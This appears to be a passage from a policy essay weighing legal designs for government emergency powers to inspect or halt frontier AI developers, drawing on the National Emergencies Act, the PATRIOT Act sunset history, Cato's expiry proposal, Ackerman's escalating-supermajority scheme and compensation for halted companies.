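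A late response may also lead to worse laws. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001. If an AI system killed thousands of people, legislators would probably approve far broader powers than anything in the 2026 bills. The ratchet effect can therefore also be an argument for emergency powers, because if the worst crises leave governments with the most power, a modest power that prevented such a crisis could leave citizens freer in the long run.

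That argument depends on the modest power preventing the crisis, which nobody can show in advance. It also assumes that officials would use the power sparingly, and the record on national emergencies doesn't support that assumption.

Posner and Vermeule's *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to a critic, also argues that emergencies have often freed governments from a stagnant status quo. The hacking of Hugging Face may have done this for AI, since it helped produce bills from both parties within days of OpenAI's disclosure, after years in which Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier models. The best time to write such a law might be after an incident that frightens people without killing anyone.

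### Ways to ease the conflict

A sunset clause makes a low threshold easier to defend, but it can fail if the wrong person controls renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president, who benefits from the power, also decides each year whether to keep it. Leaving the decision to Congress works somewhat better, but slowly. Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in March 2020, after several extensions. An article on the legal blog Notice & Comment proposes a new test for courts reviewing emergency measures, but only for stable democracies in which sunset provisions work alongside active judges and other strong checks. A sunset clause for AI halts should at least require new evidence for each renewal and give the decision to someone other than the official who issued the order.

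The Cato Institute wants emergency declarations to expire after about 20 days unless Congress approves them, with a limit of 90 days under IEEPA and a new vote each year. At present, an emergency can continue without Congress's approval. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a Supreme Court ruling made that unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the border wall emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House could not override the veto.

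Limiting emergency powers has support from both parties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* describes a new appetite in Congress for limiting them and notes that Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023 despite President Biden's opposition. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Ilya Somin (2026) urges members of Congress to use this opportunity. He and fellow law professor Joshua Braver call many existing powers "near-blank checks" in an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

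Twenty days is about a third of the time a round of improvements takes in the test case, so the wait for a vote would not make a provisional halt useless. The greater risk is that a justified halt lapses because an unrelated dispute keeps Congress from voting. A law could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote in both chambers by a fixed date. Members would also need help from independent experts to understand the evidence.

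The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind. The president could act alone for a week or two. After that, both chambers would have to approve the emergency every two months, by growing majorities. The table shows the votes needed if every member voted.

| Period | Share needed | Senators | Representatives |
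|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | No vote | – | – |
| Next two months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| Two months after that | 60 per cent | 60 | 261 |
| Two months after that | 70 per cent | 70 | 305 |
| Each further two months | 80 per cent | 80 | 348 |

The rising vote threshold works like an evidence standard that gets stricter over time. At first, members might give the president the benefit of the doubt, but reaching an 80 per cent majority would require evidence that convinced most of the opposition. Ackerman wanted the government to be able to reassure a frightened public without "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights" (*This Is Not a War*).

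The scheme suits a terrorist attack better than it suits AI. Fear usually fades after an attack, and so does the need for special powers. In the test case, the danger could grow during the halt, because rivals might catch up or thieves might obtain the weights. Yet after about six and a half months, 21 senators could end the halt, and a company with data centres in many states might find that many willing to do so. If Congress is working normally, half a year should be long enough to pass an ordinary law, which needs fewer votes, though most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. For AI, the required majority could stop rising at 60 per cent.

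**Compensation.** Ackerman also wanted the government to pay innocent people it detained in an emergency. Under existing law, an AI developer would probably get nothing for a short halt if it kept possession of its property. Paying for idle chips and salaries would make a low threshold for intervention fairer and give developers less reason to hide worrying records. It would also make officials consider the cost, although taxpayers would pay it. Paying only when the danger turned out to be false would be a mistake, since that may be impossible to establish. A fixed daily rate that excluded lost profits would be simpler, and a company that had broken safety rules could lose its right to payment.

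A design with a low threshold for inspection and a high one for halting is the most promising, because it gets officials the evidence that all the other designs depend on. An employee's tip could be enough for the government to demand records and test a model, while a halt would require evidence of a specific danger. If the government inspected every developer above a compute threshold on the same schedule, it could compare them and would have less opportunity to target one unfairly.

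Inspection powers would probably become permanent, as the ratchet theory predicts. The harm would be modest, since companies could keep working, but officials would hold valuable trade secrets and might leak them or use them to pressure a company. The law would need penalties for both.

The design fails if a developer refuses to cooperate, because the government then can't gather the evidence it needs for a halt. Congress could address this by making refusal itself a ground for a short halt. In the test case, the developer could then continue its research by letting the inspectors in.
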